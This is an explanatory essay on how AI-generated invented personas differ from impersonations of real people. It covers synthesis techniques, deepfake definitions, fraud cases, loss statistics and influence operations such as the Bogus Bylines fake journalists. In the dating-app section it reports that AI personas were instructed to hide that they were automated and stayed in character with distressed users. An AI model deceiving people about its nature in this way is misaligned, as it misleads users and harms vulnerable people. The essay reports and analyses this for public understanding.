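# Invented people and impersonated people: how the harms, the law and the safeguards compare

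## What is the difference between inventing a person and impersonating one?

People use artificial intelligence to create convincing fake people in two ways. They invent someone who has never existed, with a face, a name, a career and opinions, or they impersonate a real person, using a copy of that person's voice to say things the person never said. Forgers and con artists did both long before computers, but generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, images and sound on request, has made both cheap.

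Ervin B. Hoskins was an invented person with accounts on X and Instagram and a biography that described him as an American freelance writer. In October 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that Hoskins was one of seven fake journalists whose operators had used its software while placing articles in real news outlets. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) that Instagram's account information placed his account in Iran.

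In May 2026 a man telephoned Deborah Del Mastro, who lives in Martinez, California, and said that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. The daughter is a real person and was at work the entire time, but the man played what sounded like her crying for help. Del Mastro followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) treats the call as AI voice cloning, but the article's evidence is how the voice sounded to a frightened mother, and the police were still investigating.

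Hoskins is an invented persona, a presented person who does not exist, whether the maker used AI or worked by hand, and whether or not anyone tells the audience. The call to Del Mastro was impersonation, which means presenting words, images, sound or actions as those of a particular real person or organisation without permission. Impersonation doesn't depend on the tool either, so the call would still have counted if an accomplice who was a skilled mimic had done the crying. In both cases the audience, the people who see or hear the persona and may believe in it, has something at stake. Only in impersonation does a depicted person, the real individual whose face, voice, name or style someone has used, also have something at stake. Here that was Del Mastro's daughter, who took no part in the call and knew nothing about it until her mother rang her.

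### Making a face, a voice and a character

For several years the usual tool for synthetic faces was the generative adversarial network, or GAN, a pair of programs trained against each other. One program, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The other, the discriminator, receives both generated pictures and real photographs and scores how likely each is to be a photograph. The training procedure then adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. After many rounds with a large collection of portraits, the generator's pictures look like photographs, and each new list of random numbers produces a new face. The generator has been trained on many people's portraits, but the random numbers aren't based on any particular person.

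An impersonator can also use the same generator. The user starts with a photograph of a real person and has a program search for the z whose output is closest to it, instead of drawing z at random. This search is known as GAN inversion. Small changes to that z then age the face or make it smile. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025), a review of how academics use the word, describes GAN inversion as crucial for editing real images. So whether a generator invents a person or copies one depends on where its input comes from.

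Much the same is true of diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator. They start from visual noise and remove it in steps, guided at each step by a written description. The description "a grey-haired foreign correspondent" produces nobody in particular, but a famous name or an added reference photograph can produce a likeness of a real person.

Other techniques need a real target from the start to copy someone. Face-swapping software uses a component called an identity encoder to extract the features that make one person's face recognisable, then places them on another person's head while keeping the second person's pose and expression. Lip-synchronisation software redraws the mouth in existing footage of a speaker to match a new soundtrack.

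A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular real person. The system first learns from recordings of many speakers how text turns into speech. To imitate one of them or someone new, it uses a speaker encoder to reduce a recording to a list of numbers representing the voice's timbre and other qualities. It can then use those numbers to read any text aloud in that voice. The recording can be short because the system has already learned how people talk in general. Arshad cites tests by McAfee, a cybersecurity firm, in which three seconds of speech were enough for a clone with an 85% match to the original. McAfee has a commercial interest in the threat, and a match score doesn't measure what share of listeners would be fooled. Short samples are easy to find, since people post videos of themselves on Instagram and TikTok.

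A person's voice can be cloned without their presence or knowledge. In March 2025 the American testing organisation Consumer Reports assessed six voice-cloning products, and its researchers easily cloned voices from publicly available audio with four of them. According to Arshad, those four companies checked for consent only by asking users to tick a box confirming that they had a legal right to the voice. A speech system can also produce a voice that belongs to nobody if the user gives it a blend of several speakers.

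A chatbot character requires the least technology. The developer starts with a general language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Before every conversation, the developer gives the model a written description of the character's name, age, history, manner of speaking and subjects to avoid. The software may also save notes on earlier conversations and include them in later ones, so that the character seems to remember. Some developers train the model further on sample dialogue, or add a synthetic portrait and voice. AI companions, which are chatbots with a lasting character designed for friendship, romance or emotional support, are made this way. None of this requires a real person. Yet a developer who writes a celebrity's name into the description may get a passable imitation at once, because the model's training text included interviews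 with the celebrity and articles about them. To imitate a private person, the developer would have to supply material from that person, such as old messages.

All of these systems are built with data from real people. Someone whose portrait was among the thousands in a training collection may well object to its use, but that does not make them the person in the resulting picture. A voice clone, by contrast, is fitted to one speaker and fails if it could pass for anyone else.

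### What researchers mean by "deepfake"

The word "deepfake" appeared in November 2017, when a Reddit user published fake intimate material made by face swapping without the consent of the people shown. Many definitions still assume a real subject. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), who reviewed research on how well people detect deepfakes, describe them as synthetic media in which one person's appearance or likeness is altered to resemble another's. This requires two people, so it would exclude a portrait of an invented person. Twomey, Ching and colleagues, in *What Is So Deep About Deepfakes?*, define the term by technique, as synthetic media that use deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) to create fake images, video and audio. Their definition would include such a portrait.

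Liu and colleagues tried to count how often each view occurs. They took the 1,000 papers that Google Scholar ranked highest for "deepfake" together with "artificial intelligence", kept 826 that were peer-reviewed and met their other criteria, and found a stated or implied definition in 659. They then sorted the definitions by the relation between the source and the result:

- Transfer (A→B), in which one identity replaces another, as in a face swap: 628 papers, or 95.3%.
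- Modification (A→A′), in which the person remains the same but some attribute changes, such as age or expression: 60 papers, or 9.1%.
- Complete synthesis (∅→B), in which the person shown has no counterpart in the world: 39 papers, or 5.9%.

The shares add up to more than 100% because one paper can contain several definitions. Based on these figures, academic research on deepfakes is overwhelmingly about what people do with real identities.

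The 95.3% figure probably overstates how many definitions require a real subject. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, extracted and sorted the definitions, and the researchers checked by hand 120 papers in which the model's reasoning pointed to one category and its answer to another. Some definitions in their appendix still seem misplaced. One from 2019 is filed under transfer although it covers only realistic AI-generated face images and mentions no source identity, and so is another from that year about computer-written comments that appear human. The search also excluded any study of synthetic faces that never used the word "deepfake". Even so, a few misfiled entries could not account for the gap between 628 papers and 39, and the result matches common usage, in which a deepfake is an AI-made image, recording or video that falsely shows a real person.

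The choice of definition affects which rules would apply. Liu and colleagues suggest that regulators might require explicit consent from both people involved in a transfer and place minimal restrictions on entirely fictional people. Under that rule alone, Hoskins would be in the least regulated group. Liu and colleagues also propose rules based on deceptive intent, which would apply to him.

### Mixed cases

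Many personas are partly invented and partly taken from a real person. The forms below differ in which parts are taken and whether that person agreed.

| Case | What is real | What is invented | Who consented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen photograph under a false name | The face, and often a whole album of someone's life | The name, the biography and everything the persona writes | Nobody |
| A licensed actor's face used as a stock avatar | The actor's face, sometimes also voice and gestures | The presenter's name and role, and the script | The actor, to the terms of the licence, which may not mean approval of each script |
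| A real expert's name on text that person never wrote | The name and reputation, sometimes a photograph | The authorship | Not the expert |
| A synthetic face that happens to resemble someone | The resemblance | The face, the name and the biography | Nobody, and the maker may not know that there is anyone to ask |
| A fictional character based on a celebrity | The recognisable look, voice or manner | The character's name, story and lines | The celebrity, if there is a licence; otherwise nobody |

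A think tank called the International Burke Institute put a real professor's name and photograph on a genuine article she had not written. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the institute, which gave an address in Israel, as the apparent core of an influence operation, meaning an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. The institute's website credited the article, on migration governance, to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science. Meghan Benton, Natalia Banulescu-Bogdan and Kate Hooper had written it for the Migration Policy Institute, a research organisation. "Howell" may have been a slip for "Hooper", since the website changed the attribution to Hooper after OpenAI published its findings, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin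 content*.

Quiroz-Gutierrez also found that one of the listed authors did not know the site was using her name until the magazine *Fortune* contacted her. Others on the list, including Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, had died before the institute existed and could not have consented. The same campaign also used invented people. According to Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, it often promoted the institute through AI-generated personas and profile photographs, and its operators tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine research-hosting platforms. A whole operation is therefore rarely just "invented" or "impersonated", and each persona, sometimes each part of one, has to be classified separately.

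A real person's name and photograph also affect the audience differently. When the Burke website claimed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama as experts, it relied on names that readers already knew. A stolen photograph under a false name usually doesn't depend on recognition. Suppose a swindler courts someone online as "James, an engineer", using a stranger's holiday pictures. The target has never heard of the man in the pictures and does not believe that she is talking to him; his face only makes James look real. The man is still a depicted person, and his friends may come across the profile.

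A stock avatar is an invented presenter with a real actor's face. It does not impersonate the actor, because the actor has given permission. Any dispute is likely to be about the script, since an actor who agreed to advertise software may be dismayed to find their face used for propaganda. A character based on a celebrity is different, because changing the name does little to stop it depicting the celebrity if every viewer can tell who is meant, and such characters are often made to be recognized.

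An invented person who happens to resemble a real one is the hardest case to classify, because the maker did not set out to depict anyone real. Lawyers face this problem with the European Union's AI Act, whose definition of a deepfake depends on resemblance to something that exists. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) notes that it is unclear whether a face must belong to a real person or need only be sufficiently similar to real people.

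### Depiction, awareness and control

A persona is an impersonation if it depicts a real person and an invention if it does not. This distinction is easy to confuse with two others, which are whether the audience knows the persona is artificial and whether a human operates it.

Whether a persona depicts a real person determines whether anyone outside the conversation has a claim to be asked for consent. That claim remains even if the audience knows the persona is artificial. A clearly labelled chatbot that imitates a living singer may deceive no user, yet the singer may never have agreed to it. An invented persona can still harm people who believe in it, such as the editors who accepted articles from Hoskins. Audiences may also be only partly aware of what they are dealing with. A user may know that a companion is software without knowing who wrote its instructions, and a reader may recognise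 a portrait as synthetic but still believe the name beneath it is real.

Human control varies at least as much. The people behind the seven invented journalists typed their instructions in Persian and had ChatGPT check and revise articles and write the covering letters to editors, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* ("invented journalists", 2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar division of labour among scammers, who chose the targets themselves and used ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging than those of older scams and less obviously the work of non-native speakers. An AI companion normally has no such operator. The software composes each reply itself, and the humans most directly responsible are those at the company that runs it and whoever wrote the character.

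The people who work for a front may themselves be deceived. As well as the fake journalists, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation in Latin America that worked through a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center. According to The Straits Times, its local employees were real people who seem not to have known they were working for a Russian group, and they appear to have produced most of its original content.

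The answers can occur in any combination. Hoskins depicted no real person, deceived his readers and had human operators. The kidnapping call depicted a real woman, deceived her mother and had a man on the line giving orders. An openly artificial companion with an invented character depicts no real person, deceives nobody about its nature and replies without a human operator. Giving that companion a film star's face would change only the answer about depiction, while removing every sign that it is software would change only the answer about awareness.

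## Who is harmed in each case, and how much harm is on record?

Invented personas and impersonation can harm the wider public as well as audiences and the people depicted. Americans report losing billions of dollars a year to frauds that use one or the other. But the agencies that collect these reports sort them by the story the criminal told, such as a romance or an unpaid fine, and rarely record whether the person in the story existed.

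### The depicted person, the audience and the public

The gravest harm on record to depicted people is sexual. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews research for governments, cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. The true share may be higher, because the survey could count only people who knew about the images. Abusers overwhelmingly target women and girls, including pupils whose classmates use "nudify" apps to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Labelling the picture as fake does little for the woman in it. An equally explicit picture of an invented adult does not cause this harm, because it depicts no real person.

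Impersonation can also lose people money or damage their reputations. According to Bengio and colleagues, criminals use copied voices and faces to authorise bank transfers in the victim's name. Some banks and employers still accept a voice as proof of identity, yet Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, report error rates of up to 23% for voice-verification systems tested on high-quality synthetic speech. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, reviewed 499 publicly reported incidents. In some, imitations of real people made offensive remarks, and in one, a fake version of the podcast host Joe Rogan advertised a "male enhancement" product. A performer imitated in an advertisement loses both the endorsement fee and the chance to refuse the endorsement.

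Audiences lose money, and they may also lose a relationship that mattered to them or go on believing something false. A persona can cause these harms without copying a real person, and it can also cause sexual harm. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), sextortion, which is blackmail with intimate pictures, often begins when people believe they are talking to someone their own age who wants a relationship. Victims may send real pictures of themselves to an invented person. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025, including 11,316 about people under 20.

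Harm to the public is more diffuse. Sockpuppets, which are accounts run under false identities, can make an opinion look more popular than it is. A copy of a trusted person can give a claim false authority. Both also give people reason to doubt what is genuine. Li and colleagues found seven incidents in which it was unclear whether anyone had used generative AI, and this kind of doubt can lead to false accusations of dishonesty. They also mention magazines that closed their online submission portals because AI-generated work had overwhelmed the editors. Genuine new writers who could no longer submit stories lost an opportunity, but were unlikely to report the loss as fraud.

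### One fraud in three versions

Suppose a widow called Anna meets Daniel on a dating site, and after some weeks he asks to borrow $5,000 for an emergency operation. Daniel is invented, and his face is generated. Anna is the only person directly wronged. She is also the most likely to find out, perhaps when Daniel fails to repay her, unless a relative or bank clerk becomes suspicious first. A reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture on the web, will probably find nothing because the pictures weren't copied from anywhere. Anna's best check is to insist on meeting him in a public place before she sends anything. A video call is weaker evidence, since software can put Daniel's face on a real person during the call.

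If the fraudster has taken Daniel's pictures from the account of a real man, Mark, the fraud wrongs both Anna and Mark, as well as Mark's children if they are in the photographs. Mark or a friend of his may discover the profile, possibly before Anna has any doubts. A reverse image search could expose Daniel within a minute by leading Anna to the same pictures under Mark's name. The search won't work if Mark's account is private or the fraudster has altered the pictures enough.

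In the remaining version, Anna gets a call from someone who sounds like her brother Tom, saying he has been in a car crash and needs $5,000 at once. The fraudster has cloned Tom's voice from a video he posted. This again wrongs two people, Anna and Tom. The deception is unlikely to last the day, because Tom will learn of it as soon as anyone speaks to him. Anna can expose it by hanging up and calling the number she already has for him. Fraudsters therefore insist on urgency and secrecy, and a frightened victim may obey for hours, as Deborah Del Mastro did.

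Anna loses $5,000 in each case, but the cases differ in how many other people have a reason to raise the alarm and how much time the fraudster has. A fraudster using the invented Daniel can court her for months, and can give every target a different suitor so that no two victims recognise the same face.

### Frauds that investigators have described

OpenAI's February 2026 report covers two operations, both very likely based in Cambodia, that differ in much the same way. In the one it calls Date Bait, scammers advertised a dating service, Klub Romantis, to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist asked each man what type of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram. There, human operators using ChatGPT and automated software directed him to platforms that displayed profiles of "available girls". A "mentor" pressed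 him to complete increasingly expensive tasks, such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit.

One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data error. That is roughly $1,200, although OpenAI's caption gives $12,000. The scammers called the final, larger payment the "kill", and blocked the man once he had sent as much as he could. OpenAI does not explain where the women's profile pictures came from, so even this fraud may have harmed real people whose pictures were used.

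The other operation, False Witness, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. Its operators created at least six fake law firms that offered to recover the money, and posed as real attorneys and as IC3, the FBI unit that takes complaints from many such victims. They used ChatGPT to make a fake New York State Bar Association membership card and told clients to pay a 15% "service fee" before receiving the recovered funds. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm published warnings. OpenAI mentions no comparable warning about Klub Romantis, which had no real namesake with a reputation to protect.

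The evidence on losses is weak in both cases because it comes mainly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Their messages suggest that the Date Bait scammers were working on hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, and that individual victims of the False Witness scam lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not verify either claim, and scammers may exaggerate their results to impress their supervisors.

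Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes invented partners on a larger scale. An app studio in China built more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human and used Anthropic's model Claude to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people. The personas produced about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person. Users got a limited number of messages and matches and paid for more. The studio had instructed the personas never to reveal that they were automated and to deflect requests for video calls.

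The studio employed real people for users who wanted proof that they were talking to a person. They appeared in the same feed as the AI personas, at a ratio of about one to three, and were paid to hold live video calls and follow users on social media. Another AI model wrote some of their messages by suggesting three replies for the worker to choose from, so a user might see a real person on a video call and still be wrong about who had been writing. Some users told the personas about serious illness or acute distress, and Claude replied in character. Anthropic gives no figure for the money lost. The studio reached 25,000 people, but some of them may never have paid.

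Scammers seem to be relying more on invented people. In *Fauxmantic Overtures*, le Roux (2026) investigated a network for Graphika, which analyses online manipulation. The network used AI-generated or AI-enhanced pictures and videos of supposed dating candidates to lead people to 26 websites, where they risked losing fees and sensitive personal data. Graphika's 2025 report on romance scams had found little generative AI. Since then, le Roux writes, Graphika has increasingly found scammers moving from celebrity impersonation and stolen profile pictures to detailed fake personas. This is an investigator's observation, not a count. If it is right, fewer people will have their photos stolen, but reverse image searches will expose fewer scams, and fewer people outside the scams will have reason to report them.

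Impersonating a real person has an advantage over inventing one when the aim is to steal from a company. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with deepfakes of the firm's chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee had been suspicious of an earlier message about a secret transaction, but the familiar faces reassured them, and they made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25 million. Hong Kong police disclosed the case that February, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the company involved. An invented executive would have been little use, because the employee trusted the callers as known colleagues with authority over the money. A separate call to the real finance chief would have exposed the fraud.

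Some of the people who carry out these frauds may also be victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network probably based in or around Poipet, a Cambodian border city. The network's users recorded workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and some of their conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish any individual's circumstances, but the material fits many reports of criminal groups that lure workers to scam compounds and force them to stay.

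### Incident counts

In *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), Nahema Marchal and colleagues classified by tactic about 200 cases of misuse that appeared in news reports between January 2023 and March 2024. They coded impersonation, the most frequent tactic, separately from sockpuppeting, which they defined as creating synthetic online personas. The cases are too old to describe present use, but the coding separates impersonated people from invented ones, which most fraud statistics combine.

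Li and colleagues drew their 499 incidents from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and kept only those in which a generative system was at fault. Two researchers practised on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and settled their disagreements. They could assign each incident up to two harms and two harmed groups, along with every cause that applied. Malicious use was the most common cause, recorded in 198 incidents (about 40%). Harm to autonomy was the most common type of harm, and when malicious use caused it, the incident was usually an impersonation.

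This doesn't establish that impersonation is more common than invention. Li and colleagues warn that the press may over-report deepfake impersonations because they are sensational and easy to understand. Both collections also define an incident as a single event, which fits the Arup call much better than a fictional suitor's courtship spread over months and thousands of ordinary messages. Counting incidents also ignores their size, so a database could list the Arup theft and the entire dating-app network as one incident each.

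The researchers also found that most incidents harmed people who had not knowingly used the AI system. In a cloned-voice call, the fraudster is the user, and the category "individuals beyond the end user" includes both the mother who hears the voice and the daughter whose voice it resembles. The finding therefore doesn't prove that depicted people suffer most. When the researchers could not tell whether any harm had occurred, they coded the worst plausible outcome, so the totals include some harms that may never have happened.

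### Official loss figures

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, received reports of about $16 billion in fraud losses for 2025, the highest figure on record. Imposter scams accounted for $3.5 billion of that, according to *Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year* (Agostino, 2026). This includes $1 billion lost to people posing as businesses and $920 million lost to people posing as government officials. Most people who reported an imposter scam had lost no money.

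The FTC's "imposter" category is broader than impersonation because it includes romance scams, in which the suitor may never have existed. A consumer alert from the FTC (2026) puts reported romance losses at "$1.48 million", up 22%. This is almost certainly an error for $1.48 billion, since the FBI alone recorded $929 million. If so, romance scams account for roughly two-fifths of all imposter losses, more than either business or government impersonation scams.

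The FBI publishes more detail. The table below gives its 2025 figures for the crime types most likely to involve a false person. The last two columns cover complaints that mentioned AI.

| Crime type | Complaints | Reported losses | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Confidence or romance | 23,159 | $929.3 million | 626 | $19.0 million |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $797.9 million | 260 | $7.1 million |
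| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | 574 | $19.5 million |
| Investment | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | 4,356 | $632.0 million |
| Identity theft | 31,675 | $185.8 million | 460 | $1.6 million |

All three of Anna's frauds would probably go into the top row, because the FBI's romance category also includes calls from supposed relatives in distress. The category therefore mixes invented suitors, stolen photographs and cloned voices. The FBI reports losses of over $5 million to distress scams, but doesn't make clear whether that sum covers only calls with an AI-generated voice. People aged 60 and over lost $584 million to confidence and romance fraud, or 63% of the total.

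The investment row also includes victims of invented suitors. The FBI assigns each complaint only one crime type, and it notes that cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, may start on dating apps. Operators in the Poipet network, for example, used dating personas to win people's trust and then introduced them to false investments in cryptocurrency and gold, while others posed as police and demanded fines. Victims of this one network could be spread across several rows.

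The AI columns are even less reliable as a measure of how often criminals use AI. A complaint gets the AI label if it mentions AI, which depends largely on what the victim noticed. Anna would suspect a cloned voice as soon as the real Tom answered his phone, but she might never learn that a language model had written Daniel's letters. The label therefore probably misses more invented personas than copied ones. In romance cases, complaints mentioning AI account for only 2% of losses. The FBI takes a similar gap between AI-related and total losses in investment fraud as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved, but it could also mean that many scammers still do not use AI.

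The FTC's figures should not be added to the FBI's, because the same loss may be in both. The FTC pools reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Greisman, an FTC official quoted in the article, says reported losses are just a fraction of actual ones.

Neither set of figures lists synthetic identity fraud separately. In this crime, someone combines real identity data, such as a Social Security number, with a false name and date of birth. They then open accounts for the resulting "person", repay small loans until the credit record looks good, borrow as much as possible and disappear. The case is mixed because the borrower is invented but the number may belong to someone real, perhaps a child who will not apply for credit for years. The lender may treat the loss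 as an ordinary bad debt. If the number's owner complained, the FBI would probably record identity theft, but the $185.8 million in that row covers many other misuses of personal data and omits any losses that lenders never reported.

People are also more likely to report impersonation than invention. Mark, Tom and the impersonated law firm can all report a fraud in which they lost no money, and the FBI has its own reasons to act when someone copies its website. When a suitor is wholly invented, only the target is likely to complain, and she may still be in love with him. Even after she learns the truth, she may be too embarrassed to report it, a problem that Bengio and colleagues identify in AI-enabled fraud generally. A complaint form could ask whether the face, voice or name belonged to a real person, but many victims of romance fraud would not know.

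## How do invented journalists and crowds gain credibility?

Unlike a fraudster who invents a suitor to convince one person at a time, people who run influence operations want many strangers to accept an opinion. They invent personas that look like independent sources, such as a reporter, a freelance commentator or a crowd of ordinary people who share that opinion. An invented commentator starts with no reputation, so the operators must build one or rely on that of a publication readers already trust.

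### Generated faces and the Breakout Scale

For years, people who ran sockpuppets took their profile pictures from real accounts, and investigators could often find the originals with a reverse image search. In December 2019 Facebook removed a network that promoted The BL, an American media outlet. Researchers at Graphika and at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, found GAN-generated faces on dozens of its fake accounts, one of the first times anyone had seen them in bulk. These faces had no originals, but early generators put the eyes at almost the same point in every picture, so an investigator could lay suspect portraits over one another and see the eyes line up.

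Oliver Taylor, supposedly a student at the University of Birmingham, had published several opinion pieces on Israeli and Jewish news sites before Reuters exposed him in July 2020. The university had no record of him, and experts who examined his portrait for Reuters thought a computer had made it. Taylor depicted no real person, but the persona was still used to harm two real people. An article under his name described Mazen Masri, an academic in London, and his wife, the campaigner Ryvka Barnard, as "known terrorist sympathizers", which they denied.

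Fake columnists do not depend on AI. OpenAI compared the Iranian personas it exposed in 2026 to "Alice Donovan", a fictitious journalist in a Russian campaign of 2017, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists* (2026). Michigan Public (2024) reported similar comments from Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, when the company published an early set of cases. He said AI helped operators to write more and translate better, but did not solve their main problem of distributing the material in a way that seemed credible.

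Nimmo had already devised the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020. It sorts influence operations into six categories by how far their material has spread beyond the accounts that first posted it.

| Category | How far the material has spread |
|---:|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms but only one community on each |
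| 3 | Several communities on several platforms, but not the mainstream media |
| 4 | Mainstream media carry it |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

Most operations that OpenAI tracks fall in the bottom two categories, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). An Iranian operation in 2024 posted on several platforms, but OpenAI found no evidence that real people widely shared its material. Maginative's *OpenAI Disrupts Iranian Influence Operation That Used ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI put it in Category 2. The fake Burke Institute, which borrowed the names of real scholars, reached the lower end of Category 3.

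The scale measures how far an operation spreads, not whether people believe it. An article in a newspaper with a few thousand readers can put an operation in Category 4 even if every reader disagrees with it. The steps aren't equal, so Category 4 doesn't mean twice the effect of Category 2. Investigators must also decide what counts as mainstream media, and in OpenAI's reports they work for the company whose product the operators used.

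### Bogus Bylines

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which described the network behind Ervin B. Hoskins. OpenAI named the network Bogus Bylines. Its other six invented writers were Noah Lamington, Sophia Gonzalez, Michael Harrison, Ericka Feusier, Jenny Williams and Alice Johnson. The network presented most of them as American, but said Lamington lived in New Zealand.

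*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how the operators used ChatGPT to prepare articles for submission, much as a freelance writer might use an assistant. They gave it an English draft and a particular publication's submission guidelines, and asked how well the draft met them. After approving ChatGPT's suggested changes, they asked it for a covering email to the editor. The editor therefore received an article of the right length and tone, with a polite email that named the publication.

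The operators also prepared for editors who looked up the author. Harrison had accounts on Medium, X and Facebook, and ChatGPT wrote his professional biography. Hoskins had accounts on four platforms. Each published article then made the next one easier to place. Middle East Monitor's *Ervin Hoskins* (2026), an author page on a news and opinion site, dates from 29 April, almost five months before his column appeared in Florida. Anyone who searched for Hoskins that autumn could have found the page, the profiles and articles on other sites. These would have looked like independent evidence that he existed, although they all depended on what the operators had said about him.

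OpenAI counted almost 100 articles published between July 2025 and October 2026, or about six a month, including copies that other sites had republished. The pace increased in March 2026, after war broke out between Iran, Israel and the United States. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as putting the number of outlets at "roughly a dozen", while the *Washington Post* reported at least 20, according to *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of its article.

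A few publications accounted for much of the success. Middle East Monitor, which describes itself as supportive of the Palestinian cause, ran at least 21 articles under four of the false names, roughly a fifth of the total. The Jerusalem Post found Feusier's work on *Eurasia Review*, *Common Dreams* and *IA Forum*, and an article by Lamington about Israeli politics in *International Policy Digest*. Small publications with few staff and an interest in world affairs often depend on outside contributors. Antiwar.com, for example, accepts submissions from anyone who meets its standards (Anzalone and Garris, 2026, *Antiwar.com’s Fight To Keep the Scourge of AI-Generated Articles Off Our Site*).

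The same operators also tried to create a crowd. Their accounts posted comments in Persian and English, often minutes apart. Iran Journal reports more than two dozen bursts of hostile Persian replies to Iran International, a television channel based in Britain. The comments usually got only a few likes, many of them from the operation's other accounts. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2. Since the operators and their main tool were the same, the difference probably came from the editors, who gave the articles they accepted an audience that the operators' own accounts could not attract.

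The operators' internal reports hid this failure because they measured success by how many people viewed the posts the operators commented on. If half a million people watched a news clip and thirty of them scrolled down to a fake comment, the operators would count half a million views. OpenAI calls this method misleading. It also thinks the network resembled a company running campaigns for hire, although it couldn't identify the company or a client. If there was a paying client, the operators may have been deceiving the client as well as the readers.

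OpenAI had banned all the accounts by August 2026, but articles continued to appear until October. Some may have been waiting in editors' queues, or the operators may have kept producing them with another program or without one. Closing the accounts did not warn editors who already had a submission from Hoskins.

### How a Hoskins column reached Florida

On 22 September 2026 the *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly newspaper in Gulf County, Florida (population about 15,000), published a column by Hoskins on the cost of American power in the Iran war. The column warned Americans that they would still be paying for the war after the fighting ended. OpenAI's online verification tool later identified the accompanying photograph of the author as an image made with OpenAI's software.

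The column came to the *Star* from PeaceVoice, a small liberal think tank in Oregon that had been sending it articles for years. David Adlerstein, the publisher, seldom used them because the county is very conservative. According to Сизов, Adlerstein made an exception for Hoskins because the column was thought-provoking and not the kind of harsh attack on President Trump that would have annoyed many readers. Adlerstein judged the article on sensible grounds, but he relied on PeaceVoice for the author's identity because he knew and trusted the organisation.

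PeaceVoice did not know that Hoskins was invented. It already prohibited AI-written submissions, and Tom Hastings, its founding director, said it had tightened that policy after OpenAI contacted him. Such a policy would not have settled the question that Adlerstein had left to PeaceVoice, because it covers how someone wrote an article rather than who the author was. An operator in Iran could have followed the policy by writing the column by hand and still signed it as an American. The policy could also have excluded a column by a real American who had asked ChatGPT for a first draft.

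Readers, in turn, relied on the *Star*. They were the least able to check the author, and they had little reason to try because the column ran in a local newspaper. The social networks had the most useful evidence, because Instagram's account information pointed to Iran. Meta, which owns Instagram, removed the Hoskins account in August, a month before the column appeared. This took away a false credential, but also a clue that an editor might have noticed. Meta had also come across the name Michael Harrison in March, when it stopped an Iranian campaign.

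Hoskins published on *Daily Kos*, an American liberal site, in its community section, where staff do not review articles before they appear. The site relied on other members to notice problems afterwards. *Daily Kos* and Middle East Monitor have both removed the articles and are reviewing their procedures.

Nobody in this chain appears to have acted in bad faith, and most of the trust was reasonable. A small newspaper can't investigate every contributor whose work arrives through an organisation it has known for years. The operators benefited because everyone could assume that somebody else had checked. They also didn't need to impersonate a known columnist, who might have seen the article and complained.

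The column may still have been right. Wars do cost money after the fighting stops, and many real Americans opposed this one. As Mina points out, an article can make a legitimate criticism of American or Israeli policy while hiding who prepared it. An argument is equally good whoever makes it, but readers seldom check every fact in a newspaper column, and they consider the writer's interests when deciding what to take on trust. They would have read the same warning differently under the name of a contractor in Iran. Hoskins's supposed nationality also made the column more persuasive, because he appeared to be an American worried about his own country.

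A pseudonym does not necessarily create this problem. A dissident may write under a false name because her real one would endanger her, and her editor may know who she is. She hides her identity without claiming a nationality, career or independence she lacks.

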